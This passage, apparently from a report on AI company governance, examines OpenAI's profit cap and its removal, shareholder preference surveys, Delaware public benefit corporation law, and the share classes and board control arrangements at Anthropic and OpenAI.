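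An outsider usually can't tell which reason applied. Publicity is a clue, because managers who act for customers or shareholders want them to know. Profits are less helpful. The studies that Bénabou and Tirole review find no link, or a slightly positive one, between responsible behaviour and returns. Foresight and delegation should raise profit and managers' private causes should lower it, so a mixture of the three could produce almost any average. Rich companies can also more easily afford good works, which would create a positive link even if the works earned nothing.

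### OpenAI's cap on returns

According to Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion to the nonprofit in 2015, but donations then declined because people who might have given money to OpenAI invested in its for-profit competitors instead. By March 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It said no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, and set up what it called a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.

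Returns to investors and employees above a limit went to the nonprofit, and for the first round the limit was 100 times the investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who put in $10 million would stop earning only after receiving $1 billion. Early investors included the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which might have been practising delegated philanthropy, and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, which presumably wanted a return. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

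Investors gave up little by accepting the cap. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who expects to receive either the maximum or nothing breaks even if the chance of success is 1%. The cap removed only returns above that level, which few people in 2019 thought likely enough to pay for. TechCrunch's reporter sympathised with people who worried that the structure was limited in name only.

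When a cap binds, it changes what investors want. Suppose they have put in $10 billion and can receive at most $100 billion. A careful plan would certainly earn $100 billion. A bold one has a 5% chance of earning $3 trillion by automating a large part of the economy, and otherwise earns nothing. The bold plan has the higher expected profit, at $150 billion, so uncapped investors who cared only about expected returns would choose it. Capped investors would expect $5 billion from the bold plan and $100 billion from the careful one.

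A cap therefore removes investors' incentive to pursue the largest outcomes, and full automation is the largest of all. If a company had promised investors $130 billion in total and then began making $1 trillion a year, it would pay them off in about seven weeks. After that, their stakes would pay them nothing more, however well or badly the company did.

But the incentive remains, because somebody owns the excess. In the example, the nonprofit would get nothing from the careful plan and could expect $145 billion from the bold one, so a nonprofit board that wanted as much money as possible for good causes would be more reckless than the investors. The design therefore depended on a board that cared about how the money was made. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes, and barred them from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

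### Why investors wanted the cap removed

OpenAI negotiated its profit caps with each investor separately and expected them to fall as the risk fell. In 2021 Altman said they were in "single digits", according to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, noted that the size of the cap was still not transparent.

A lower cap is fair to an investor only if failure has become much less likely, because venture capital depends on rare, huge successes and a cap limits the return from them. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of earning 30 times her money and a 90% chance of losing it all. Without a cap, she expects to triple her money. With a cap of 6 times her money, she expects to get back 60 cents on the dollar, so she should refuse.

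The problem gets worse the longer investors wait, because a return of 6 times is worth 43% a year over five years but only about 13% a year over fifteen. This may be why OpenAI reportedly decided in 2023 to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the rises compounded, a cap of 6 times would reach 37 times after ten years and 230 times after twenty, more than twice the first-round limit of 2019.

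By 2024 investors could also buy into competitors that had no profit cap, and OpenAI needed far more money. It expected to lose roughly $5 billion that year, according to a newspaper report that Jones quotes. Late in the year it raised $6.6 billion. That money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no caps on profit (Ebrahim, 2026, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*).

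This condition shows how investors can influence a decision that is not theirs to make. The nonprofit's board still had the right to refuse, just as it had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but refusing would now leave a loss-making company owing $6.6 billion. The condition also protected the investors. If their returns were going to be limited, as a lender's are, they wanted a lender's right to repayment even if the project disappointed.

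In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation and to free the business from the nonprofit's control, which its leaders said was necessary to secure more investment. After public opposition, including an appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October it removed the cap on investors' profits. Microsoft, which had invested $13.8 billion, received about 27% of a company that investors came to value at more than $500 billion. Its stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested and already more than a single-digit cap would have allowed. In December the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

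Contract-failure theory fits OpenAI's case well. It predicts that founders will leave the nonprofit form as expected profits grow, and that a promise is weak if its makers can revise it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that it could revise its promise, writing that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Property-rights theory predicts the split result, in which investors gained the right to unlimited profit and the nonprofit kept formal control. Jones doubts that the cap ever mattered much, because he thinks there was no practical limit on the profit OpenAI might have distributed.

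### Mission as a means and as an end

If a founder limits profit for commercial reasons, the company will keep the limit only as long as it brings in customers, staff or goodwill worth more than the profit it gives up. The company will prefer limits it can undo, and it will look after the people whose goodwill it needs, such as its researchers, but not bystanders in another country. The motive of attracting staff would weaken as the company approached full automation, because once AI did its research, it would no longer need researchers who care about such limits.

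Selfish founders can still create a company that does not maximise profit. The nonprofit entrepreneur in the table chose that legal form for his own gain, but once he has the customer's money he supplies a quality of 4, even though 2 would cost him less. For such a company, the strength of the restriction matters more than the founder's motive. A company can be maximising profit when it signs a restriction and then act against profit for decades, if nobody finds a way out of the restriction.

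A founder who values the mission for its own sake will give up money to keep control, like the founders who gave up an extra sixth of their project. He will also protect people who can do nothing for the company. But he will remove a cap on profit if he believes the mission needs more computing power than investors whose returns are capped will fund, which is how OpenAI's leaders explained their plan. Either kind of founder might therefore have removed the cap, so its removal is weak evidence of their motives. The decision to leave the nonprofit in control is hardly better evidence, because OpenAI made it under pressure from critics and with two attorneys general involved.

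A promise that OpenAI made in 2019 would be a better test of whether a company accepts such limits only to recruit staff. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. The promise may have helped it to recruit idealistic staff. But when the time came to keep it, OpenAI would have to give up its independence and its investors' money, and a company that had made the promise only for that reason would have no reason to keep it.

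## Surveys and experiments: what shareholders want from firms

Friedman's case for profit assumes that owners generally want money. Researchers can test this by asking shareholders what they want or by observing what they do with their own money.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that managers should serve the owners. But owners are ordinary people, some of whom buy electric cars or free-range chicken because they don't want to harm others. Hart and Zingales ask why an owner who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same. A company that served her would maximise shareholder welfare, meaning everything its owners care about, instead of the value of their shares.

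Friedman would say that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend their dividends on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable gifts, because a shareholder can give to charity as easily as a company can. They reject it where one act produces both the profit and the harm, and nobody else can cheaply undo the harm. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings. Refusing to sell them may do more good than spending the profits on gun control.

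### Why shareholders may sell what they would vote to keep

Suppose a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or earn $100 and cause none. In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder feels responsible for the harm in proportion to her stake. If she owns 1% of the shares, the clean plan costs her 50 cents and prevents 60 cents of the harm she feels responsible for. She votes for it if she values preventing a dollar of harm to others at more than about 83 cents of her own money.

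The same person would not buy the polluting company for $150 to clean it up, because she would end up with a company worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money has the opposite incentive. He can offer $120 for the clean company and announce that, if he wins, he will buy out anyone who refused for the equivalent of $110. Each shareholder is too small to affect the result, so each does best to sell, even if most would have voted against the bid. The bidder then switches to the polluting plan. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

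They add that American law now makes such bids difficult, and that common takeover defences in effect force a vote. They think the drift may continue anyway if directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximise share value. They therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy.

Competition can make it easier to win a shareholder vote for a clean method over a dirty one. If the price falls so low that the clean method earns nothing and the dirty one earns little, shareholders give up less profit by choosing the clean one. Hart and Zingales leave open what shareholders should do when a rival would cause the harm anyway, a dilemma that a company in an AI race faces.

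### What Americans said they would vote for

For *What Do Shareholders Want?* (2026), Ericson put such a vote to a roughly representative sample from the RAND American Life Panel in autumn 2023. After Ericson dropped inattentive respondents, 436 remained, of whom 47% owned shares. The others had to imagine owning $100 worth.

Respondents could vote for prices that maximised present and future profit, or for lower prices that would cost the company $1 million and benefit consumers by $64 million. The next question offered a smaller benefit to those who chose lower prices and a larger one to those who chose profit. After eight questions, Ericson could estimate the benefit at which each person was indifferent between the two options. Someone who was indifferent at $4 million puts a weight of 0.25 on consumers, so she would give up 25 cents of profit to bring them $1.

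Only 7.3% voted for profit every time. The median weight was 0.44 for the whole sample, 0.27 for stockholders and 0.80 for non-stockholders. Ericson also asked about giving up profit for environmental benefits, and the median stockholder gave those benefits a weight of 0.27 as well.

The 7% figure is the right measure of *pure* profit maximisation, but the test is extreme. To count as a pure profit maximiser, a respondent had to refuse consumers more than $120 million to save the company $1 million. Someone who would give up a dollar of profit only for $100 of benefit would act almost the same in practice, but only another 3.6% of respondents had a weight between zero and 0.01.

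At the other end, 42% would give up a dollar of profit for less than a dollar of consumer benefit, and most of these chose consumers however small the benefit. That looks more like a general dislike of high prices than a considered trade-off. These answers make the average weight unreliable, so Ericson relies on the median.

A separate group of panel members, who owned shares and had taken part in an earlier study of finance, were the most like active investors and cared less about consumers. The median weight they wanted the company to give consumers was 0.08, and 19% wanted pure profit maximisation. The other four-fifths wanted some weight on consumers, but typically a small one.

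Respondents also expected other shareholders to be much more selfish than themselves. The median respondent thought a weight of only about 0.02 would win a majority vote. Respondents may have misjudged other people, or the people who own most of the shares may indeed want something different.

### Why a small price cut costs almost nothing

Ericson's weight plays the same role as μ in Lehr and Restrepo's pricing rule. In their example, a monopolist's AI costs $1 to supply and the most profitable price is $1.50. If the firm sells 100 units at that price, it makes $50 in profit. Cutting the price by a cent loses $1 on those sales but attracts about two more buyers, who add just over 99 cents of profit. The firm's profit therefore falls by less than a cent, while its customers gain about $1.

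The result doesn't depend on these numbers. The first tiny cut always costs the firm almost nothing, and each further cut costs more, because the firm earns less on each additional sale. The table applies the survey's weights to the same example.

| Weight on $1 of consumer benefit | Price | Profit given up | Buyers' gain for each $1 of profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure profit maximiser) | $1.50 | None | |
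| 0.02 (what respondents expected to win a vote) | $1.49 | 0.03% | $100 |
| 0.27 (median stockholder) | $1.32 | 6% | $7 |
| 0.44 (median respondent) | $1.23 | 17% | $4 |

Respondents don't seem to have known this. When Ericson asked how much consumers would gain if a typical company gave up $1 million by lowering its prices, 40% chose about $1 million or less.

### What selfish shareholders would want

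Shareholders who care only about themselves may still want lower prices, because they are also customers. The richest tenth of Americans own about 71% of shares and account for about 22% of consumption. Suppose companies across the economy cut their prices, losing 31 cents of profit for every dollar consumers gain. The richest tenth would lose 71% of the 31 cents and gain 22% of the dollar, both of which come to 22 cents. They would be indifferent, so even without altruism they should put a weight of 0.22/0.71, or 0.31, on consumers.

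Most households own so few shares that self-interest alone would lead them to put a weight well above 1 on consumers. Ericson gets a median weight of 0.28 when counting people in proportion to the shares they own. Self-interest alone could therefore explain why the survey's stockholders put a weight of 0.27 on consumers, though they could not all have done this calculation in their heads.

The calculation assumes that shareholders own a little of every company, as an index fund investor does. A founder who owns 1% of an AI company buys a far smaller share of its output, so her selfish weight is close to zero. In Ericson's model, her weight would rise to about 0.5 if she were altruistic enough to value a dollar in anyone else's hands as much as a cent in her own. But it would stay near zero if she felt responsible only for her own 1% of the consequences, as Hart and Zingales assume.

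### Choices with real money

Respondents had no money at stake in the survey vote, and people may describe themselves as more generous than they are. Ericson argues in defence that real shareholder votes are much the same, since one small investor almost never decides the result.

*Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, studied a pension fund that gave its members a real vote on its sustainable investment policy. About two-thirds backed a more sustainable policy, even when they expected it to hurt returns. A comparison group made the same choice hypothetically, and the study found no difference between the groups.

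Investors look less generous when they have to act alone. Riedl and Smeets (2016), in *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?*, linked customer records from a large Dutch fund company to an anonymous game with real money. One player sent money to an investor, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor decided how much to return. Investors who shared equally were 14 percentage points more likely to own a socially responsible share fund than those who kept it all. Most investors expected such funds to earn less than ordinary ones, and the funds' owners paid higher fees. But only about 2% of the company's accounts (3,382 of roughly 148,000) held such a fund.

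This 2% isn't strictly comparable with the two-thirds who voted for sustainability, because choosing a fund takes effort and some customers may never have noticed the responsible ones. The gap still fits Hart and Zingales's prediction that people will vote for things they would not buy on their own.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) argue in *Exit versus Voice* that a binding shareholder vote produces the best result for society if a majority of investors are even slightly altruistic. Suppose a company could prevent $200 million of harm by spending $100 million. An investor with a millionth of the shares would lose $100 if it did. If she values other people's money at even 1% of her own, society's net benefit of $100 million is worth $1 million to her, so she votes yes.

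Selling shares works much less well than voting, because selfish investors buy them at a small discount and the company carries on. Unless everybody cares a great deal about others, selling cannot achieve what a vote can. But if most investors are entirely selfish, selling does more than voting, though neither generally solves the problem.

This case for voting assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm. Shareholders who disagreed about whether a model was dangerous could all be altruistic and still vote against each other.

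### Investors who pay for a good cause without checking its size

Experiments also suggest that investors reward the appearance of a mission more reliably than its effects. In *The moral preferences of investors* (2025), Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues ran online auctions of shares in invented companies. Some companies gave part of their profit to charity, and others took money from a charity's fund and paid it to shareholders. Bidders valued each dollar given to or taken from charity at about 61 cents.

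In one version the gift was made regardless of who owned the share, and in another only if the bidder bought it. A bidder who wanted to do good should have paid extra only in the second version, but bids were about the same in both. The bidders were online workers with a few dollars at stake, but the results held among graduates who used a share-trading platform and when the stakes were five times larger.

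Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, offered experienced Dutch investors a choice between two funds that differed only in how much carbon dioxide they saved. For ten randomly chosen participants, the researchers invested €1,000 according to their answers. Participants would pay about €42 in extra fees for a fund that saved half a tonne and €49 for one that saved five tonnes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The amount they would pay did rise with financial returns, from €13 extra for a fund with past returns half a percentage point higher to €121 for one with returns five points higher.

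Wealthy investors who specialised in social impact were just as insensitive to the number of tonnes. Bonnefon's bidders did pay in proportion to the benefit, perhaps because it was stated in dollars, which they could compare with their bids. The benefits of AI safety are harder to measure than tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company that wanted only profit could raise money more cheaply by looking careful, but it might gain little more by being ten times as careful.

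### From ordinary companies to AI

Ericson's main question was about an unnamed company whose lower prices would help consumers. Cheaper AI would also lower the pay of people who compete with it, as in Lehr and Restrepo's model. A weight of 0.27 on consumers does not measure how much stockholders would give up to protect those workers.

The environmental question is a closer match for safety. If stockholders gave the same weight to preventing an AI disaster, the median stockholder would accept a delay that cost $500 million if it prevented more than about $1.9 billion of expected harm. Removing a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster would be enough. This goes well beyond the survey, because Ericson's respondents knew exactly what they would get for the lost profit.

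Some surveys ask investors about AI, but mostly about companies that use it rather than build it. In autumn 2025 the nonprofit Just Capital (2025) surveyed 98 institutional investors and analysts, along with corporate leaders and the American public. It reports that 62% of the investors and 53% of the public rated AI safety and security a top concern.

The public and investors differed over who should get the profits from AI. The public wanted companies to spread them across several uses, including lower prices and support for laid-off workers, while investors had other priorities. Even so, Just Capital's chief executive said in Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025) that investors were giving companies "permission to focus on safety and social stability". Such permission is easy to give because the survey did not specify how much investors would have to give up. The investors in this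 first survey were also members of a charitable foundation or guests at its events, and Just Capital (2026) recruited the next group differently, so changes between the surveys are hard to interpret.

Professional investors matter more than households in practice, because funds usually cast the votes. Ericson notes that fund managers may not know what their customers want, and that BlackRock and Vanguard are looking at ways to let customers choose how to vote. In *Investor Democracy*, Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026) propose that pension funds let members hear balanced expert evidence and deliberate before giving their views. That might help with a subject as unfamiliar as AI risk.

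Better polling would not give these households control of a frontier AI company, where founders or a body set up to protect the company's mission often hold the deciding votes. If someone owns Microsoft shares through a pension fund, the fund votes at Microsoft's shareholder meetings, Microsoft's managers decide what to do with the company's stake in OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

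## Legal documents: what charters, trusts and voting shares require

Shareholders can make a company pursue profit, or give some of it up, only through its directors. The directors' duties come from state law and the company's charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large listed US companies.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act with care and loyalty, and aim to increase the company's value for its stockholders. Courts seldom check whether a decision served that aim, provided the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. A board that held back a model for two months could almost always satisfy a court by explaining that it was protecting the company's reputation.

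Courts are more likely to enforce the duty when directors openly reject it. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a defence that the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners wanted to preserve the site as a community service, but the judge held that a for-profit company could not use such a defence for an aim that did not benefit its stockholders.

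The duty also constrains directors when a company is for sale. Under a 1986 ruling about the cosmetics maker Revlon, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square.

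Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 365(a) of the state's corporation law, which Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes, requires a PBC's directors to "balance" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The law sets no weights for the three. In Lehr and Restrepo's pricing model, μ is the weight a firm puts on other people's gains and losses. PBC law requires something like a positive μ but sets no minimum, so a board that valued a dollar of public benefit at one cent of profit would still be balancing.

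Section 365(b) protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same section, owning shares is not by itself a conflict of interest, so a founder with $20 billion in the company can vote to release a profitable but doubtful model and still count as disinterested.

A PBC must report on its progress towards its mission at least every two years. The company sets its own standards for the report, and the law doesn't require an independent audit, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA explains. Some PBCs voluntarily ask B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, to certify their social and environmental practices.

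Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so $2 million bought about 24,000 of them, and an advocacy group with one wealthy backer could qualify. OpenAI is unlisted, and investors have valued it at more than $500 billion, so plaintiffs would need more than $10 billion of its stock.

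People who own no stock can't sue over how the company balances profit against the public's interests, however badly a decision hurts them, though they can still bring ordinary lawsuits for injury. The law therefore relies on stockholders to protect the public, even though they usually gain when the company neglects it.

### The 2026 ruling on selling a PBC

For years it was unclear how courts would apply these rules. The online marketplace Etsy said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it did not try to convert to a PBC. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), courts had given directors little guidance on their duties when selling a PBC until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

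The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs* puts its urgent need at $17 million. MPower turned to two existing investors, one of which had two nominees on the board. A committee of independent directors negotiated a loan that the investors could convert into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not properly tested whether anyone else would offer better terms.

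Cook dismissed the claims. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, he held that PBC directors who sell control must balance all three interests, unlike the directors in *Revlon*, whose purpose was simply to get the best value for stockholders. He then applied the protection in section 365(b), reading its last condition to mean only that a decision must not waste the company's assets. He left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than a PBC's other decisions.

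Suppose an AI company receives two cash offers, $500 billion from a rival that would drop the company's safety tests and $450 billion from one that would keep them. The directors of an ordinary company that had decided to sell would have to take the $500 billion, but after this ruling the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could take either offer.

The MPower case is weak evidence about how a court would treat a real sacrifice, because nobody in it gave up money for the public. The board needed cash, and the stockholders complained only about the price. The protection covered a deal that gave two lenders control, though it might one day cover a board that chose the more careful bidder. Cook's court is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could narrow the ruling. Simmerman and her co-writers are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its listing,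 but their account of the ruling matches the other firms'.

OpenAI's 2019 promise to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, would be a harder case. PBC directors still have to weigh stockholders' financial interests, so a merger that left stockholders with nothing would test how little weight a court would let directors give those interests.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

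Anthropic's charter adds its own rules to PBC law. Its stated purpose now refers to the long-term benefit of humanity, but Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". A director could not tell from either version whether to release a particular model.

The charter matters more for how it distributes power. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

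| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board, with one complication | No |
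| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters | No |

A buyer of Anthropic's Class A shares gets a claim on the profit but almost no influence over votes. The co-founders also vote their own Class A shares, so outside investors have less than 49.9% of the general votes. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned Class A holders that they will generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote".

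### How Anthropic fills its board

The board has seven seats, and accounts differ on how many the trust controls. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust can appoint and remove four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects only three directors on its own. It also nominates a seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director.

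The two accounts are consistent if one of the trust's four seats also needs the founders' agreement. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, noticed the same exception. The cover is compatible with it, because Anthropic writes there that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

Because of the exception, the trust has three seats of its own instead of four, so it can't replace a majority of the board unless the founders agree. With four, it could do so whenever it thought the company was neglecting its mission. The founders also can't get a majority without the trust's nominee. The arrangement protects against a sudden change of direction by either side, but it gives the trust little power to force a change on the founders.

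A dispute over the seventh seat could leave the board split three to three. According to loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. If the final charter kept that rule, Dario Amodei would break the tie. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts companies whose board one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to give a founder a say over the trust's fourth seat.

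The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it can only elect and remove directors who might do so. It is also unclear whether the board must approve a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a question. In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, whoever decides what the contracts leave open determines which aim the company pursues. At Anthropic, that is probably the managers in most cases, and most of them are founders.

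### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they gain nothing from a higher share price. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one of the five seats was vacant and the others were held by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier said could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

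Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a Class T share that let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic also wanted a way out if the experiment failed. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Critics have tried to find out how large a vote is needed to change the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post based on documents from the State of Delaware, found a voting threshold for changes, but its writer still worried that the trust might be powerless. loops later found no clause in the pre-listing charter that let stockholders override the trustees, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. So someone who reads every public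 document might still not know how to dissolve the trust.

The listing gave part of this power to a smaller group. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. This gives most weight to staff who have pledged the most, and who may care more about the public than other investors do. But these staff also have a reason to want the share price to rise, because that would increase the value of their donations.

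The founders' control will eventually end. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, and the Class E shares expire with it. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would be strongest after most of the founders had gone. The board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to replace directors. The trust's protection is therefore weakest while the founders are in charge, and the company may develop its most dangerous models in those years.

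### The founders' votes and pledges

Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Outside investors would therefore gain influence when the founders were deadlocked, for example over whether safety justified a large loss.

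The founders can keep their votes while owning very little of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. Anthropic has given 846.8 million shares to its own Public Benefit Fund, and Lichtenberg puts these at about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders own about a tenth. Each founder can give away 98% of their shares without losing the vote. If all seven did, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. A decision that cost shareholders $1 billion would then cost each founder about $300,000.

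In Jensen and Meckling's theory, this leads managers to spend other people's money on their own causes. It would also let a founder who sincerely wanted to delay a dangerous model do so at almost no personal cost. The voting structure makes the company's conduct depend heavily on what seven people want, but it provides little evidence of what they want.

The co-founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. Unless a founder has already transferred the shares or signed a contract with a particular charity, the pledge would be hard to enforce. Suppose a founder with about $20 billion of shares at the offer price keeps his pledge, and a cautious decision lowers the company's value by 1%. He loses about $40 million of his own, and the causes he supports lose $160 million. The pledge weakens his desire for personal wealth, but if he believes that these causes save lives, he has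 an unselfish reason to want profit and cares about the share price almost as much as he did before.

A company can give away part of its profit and still make decisions as a pure profit maximiser would. The gift of shares to the Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, reduced the other owners' share of the profit by about 5%. But the fund has no votes, and it gains when profit rises.

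Anthropic warned investors that it might not put their financial interests first. CNA reports that its board may not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders, and NDTV Profit reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that Anthropic's governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The reference to long-term interests is unusual. Many companies ask investors to accept lower profit now for more later, but a decision that lowers long-run profit would sacrifice profit overall.

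Still, the warning doesn't commit Anthropic to anything and, like OpenAI's caution about the future of money, may only be meant to prevent lawsuits. Anthropic wrote that its decisions "may" conflict with shareholders' interests, which would be true even if it never made such a decision. In its account of the trust, it also described PBC status as giving the board "legal latitude", which permits such decisions but doesn't require them.

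### OpenAI's mission-only rule

CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of 28 October 2025 requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. On all other matters, they strike the same three-way balance as the directors of any public benefit corporation.

The rule stops directors from treating shareholders' money as an end in itself, but they can still consider money as a means to other ends. Suppose that waiting two months to release a model would cost OpenAI $5 billion. A director could not object that investors would be poorer, but she could object that OpenAI needs the $5 billion for computing power, and that without it a less careful rival would build artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument when they said the company had to change its structure to secure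 more investment. A board that believed this argument strongly enough could obey the rule and still make the same choices as a profit maximiser.

The rule also depends on what counts as a safety question. If a model could put a million accountants out of work without endangering anyone, the directors could reasonably treat its release as a commercial decision and apply the three-way balance. OpenAI's charter may therefore require no more than Anthropic's on the economic effects of full automation.

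The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. It has much more power over the board than Anthropic's trust, which can fill only three seats on its own. Under OpenAI's own framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether to release it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to the company's safety procedures, including halting the release of a model that would otherwise meet OpenAI's safety thresholds.

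These powers appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene in the restructuring because OpenAI had been a charity, and state officials protect charities' assets. They set conditions for not objecting. Anthropic was never a charity, so it faced no similar review. OpenAI therefore has two outside enforcers that Anthropic lacks, and neither needs to own stock. It is uncertain whether the officials would use their powers, since they would have to notice a breach, understand the technology well enough to prove it and be willing to fight one of the country's most valuable companies.

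The foundation has its own reasons to hesitate. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said. At a valuation of $500 billion, the foundation's stake would be worth $130 billion, and any increase in its value would fund more charitable work. Two directors have more distance from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

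A legal right to remove managers also doesn't guarantee that directors can use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after pressure from investors and a revolt by employees, whom no charter can stop from threatening to leave.

### Founders with votes but no written mission

Shareholders have little power over Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX either. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Elon Musk controls SpaceX by himself, whereas Anthropic divides its founders' votes among seven people. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are not PBCs, so their directors owe their duty to the stockholders, and their charters give outsiders no mission to enforce.

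When Google listed in 2004, its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". The motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Without a legal commitment, whether a company keeps to such a principle depends on its founders.

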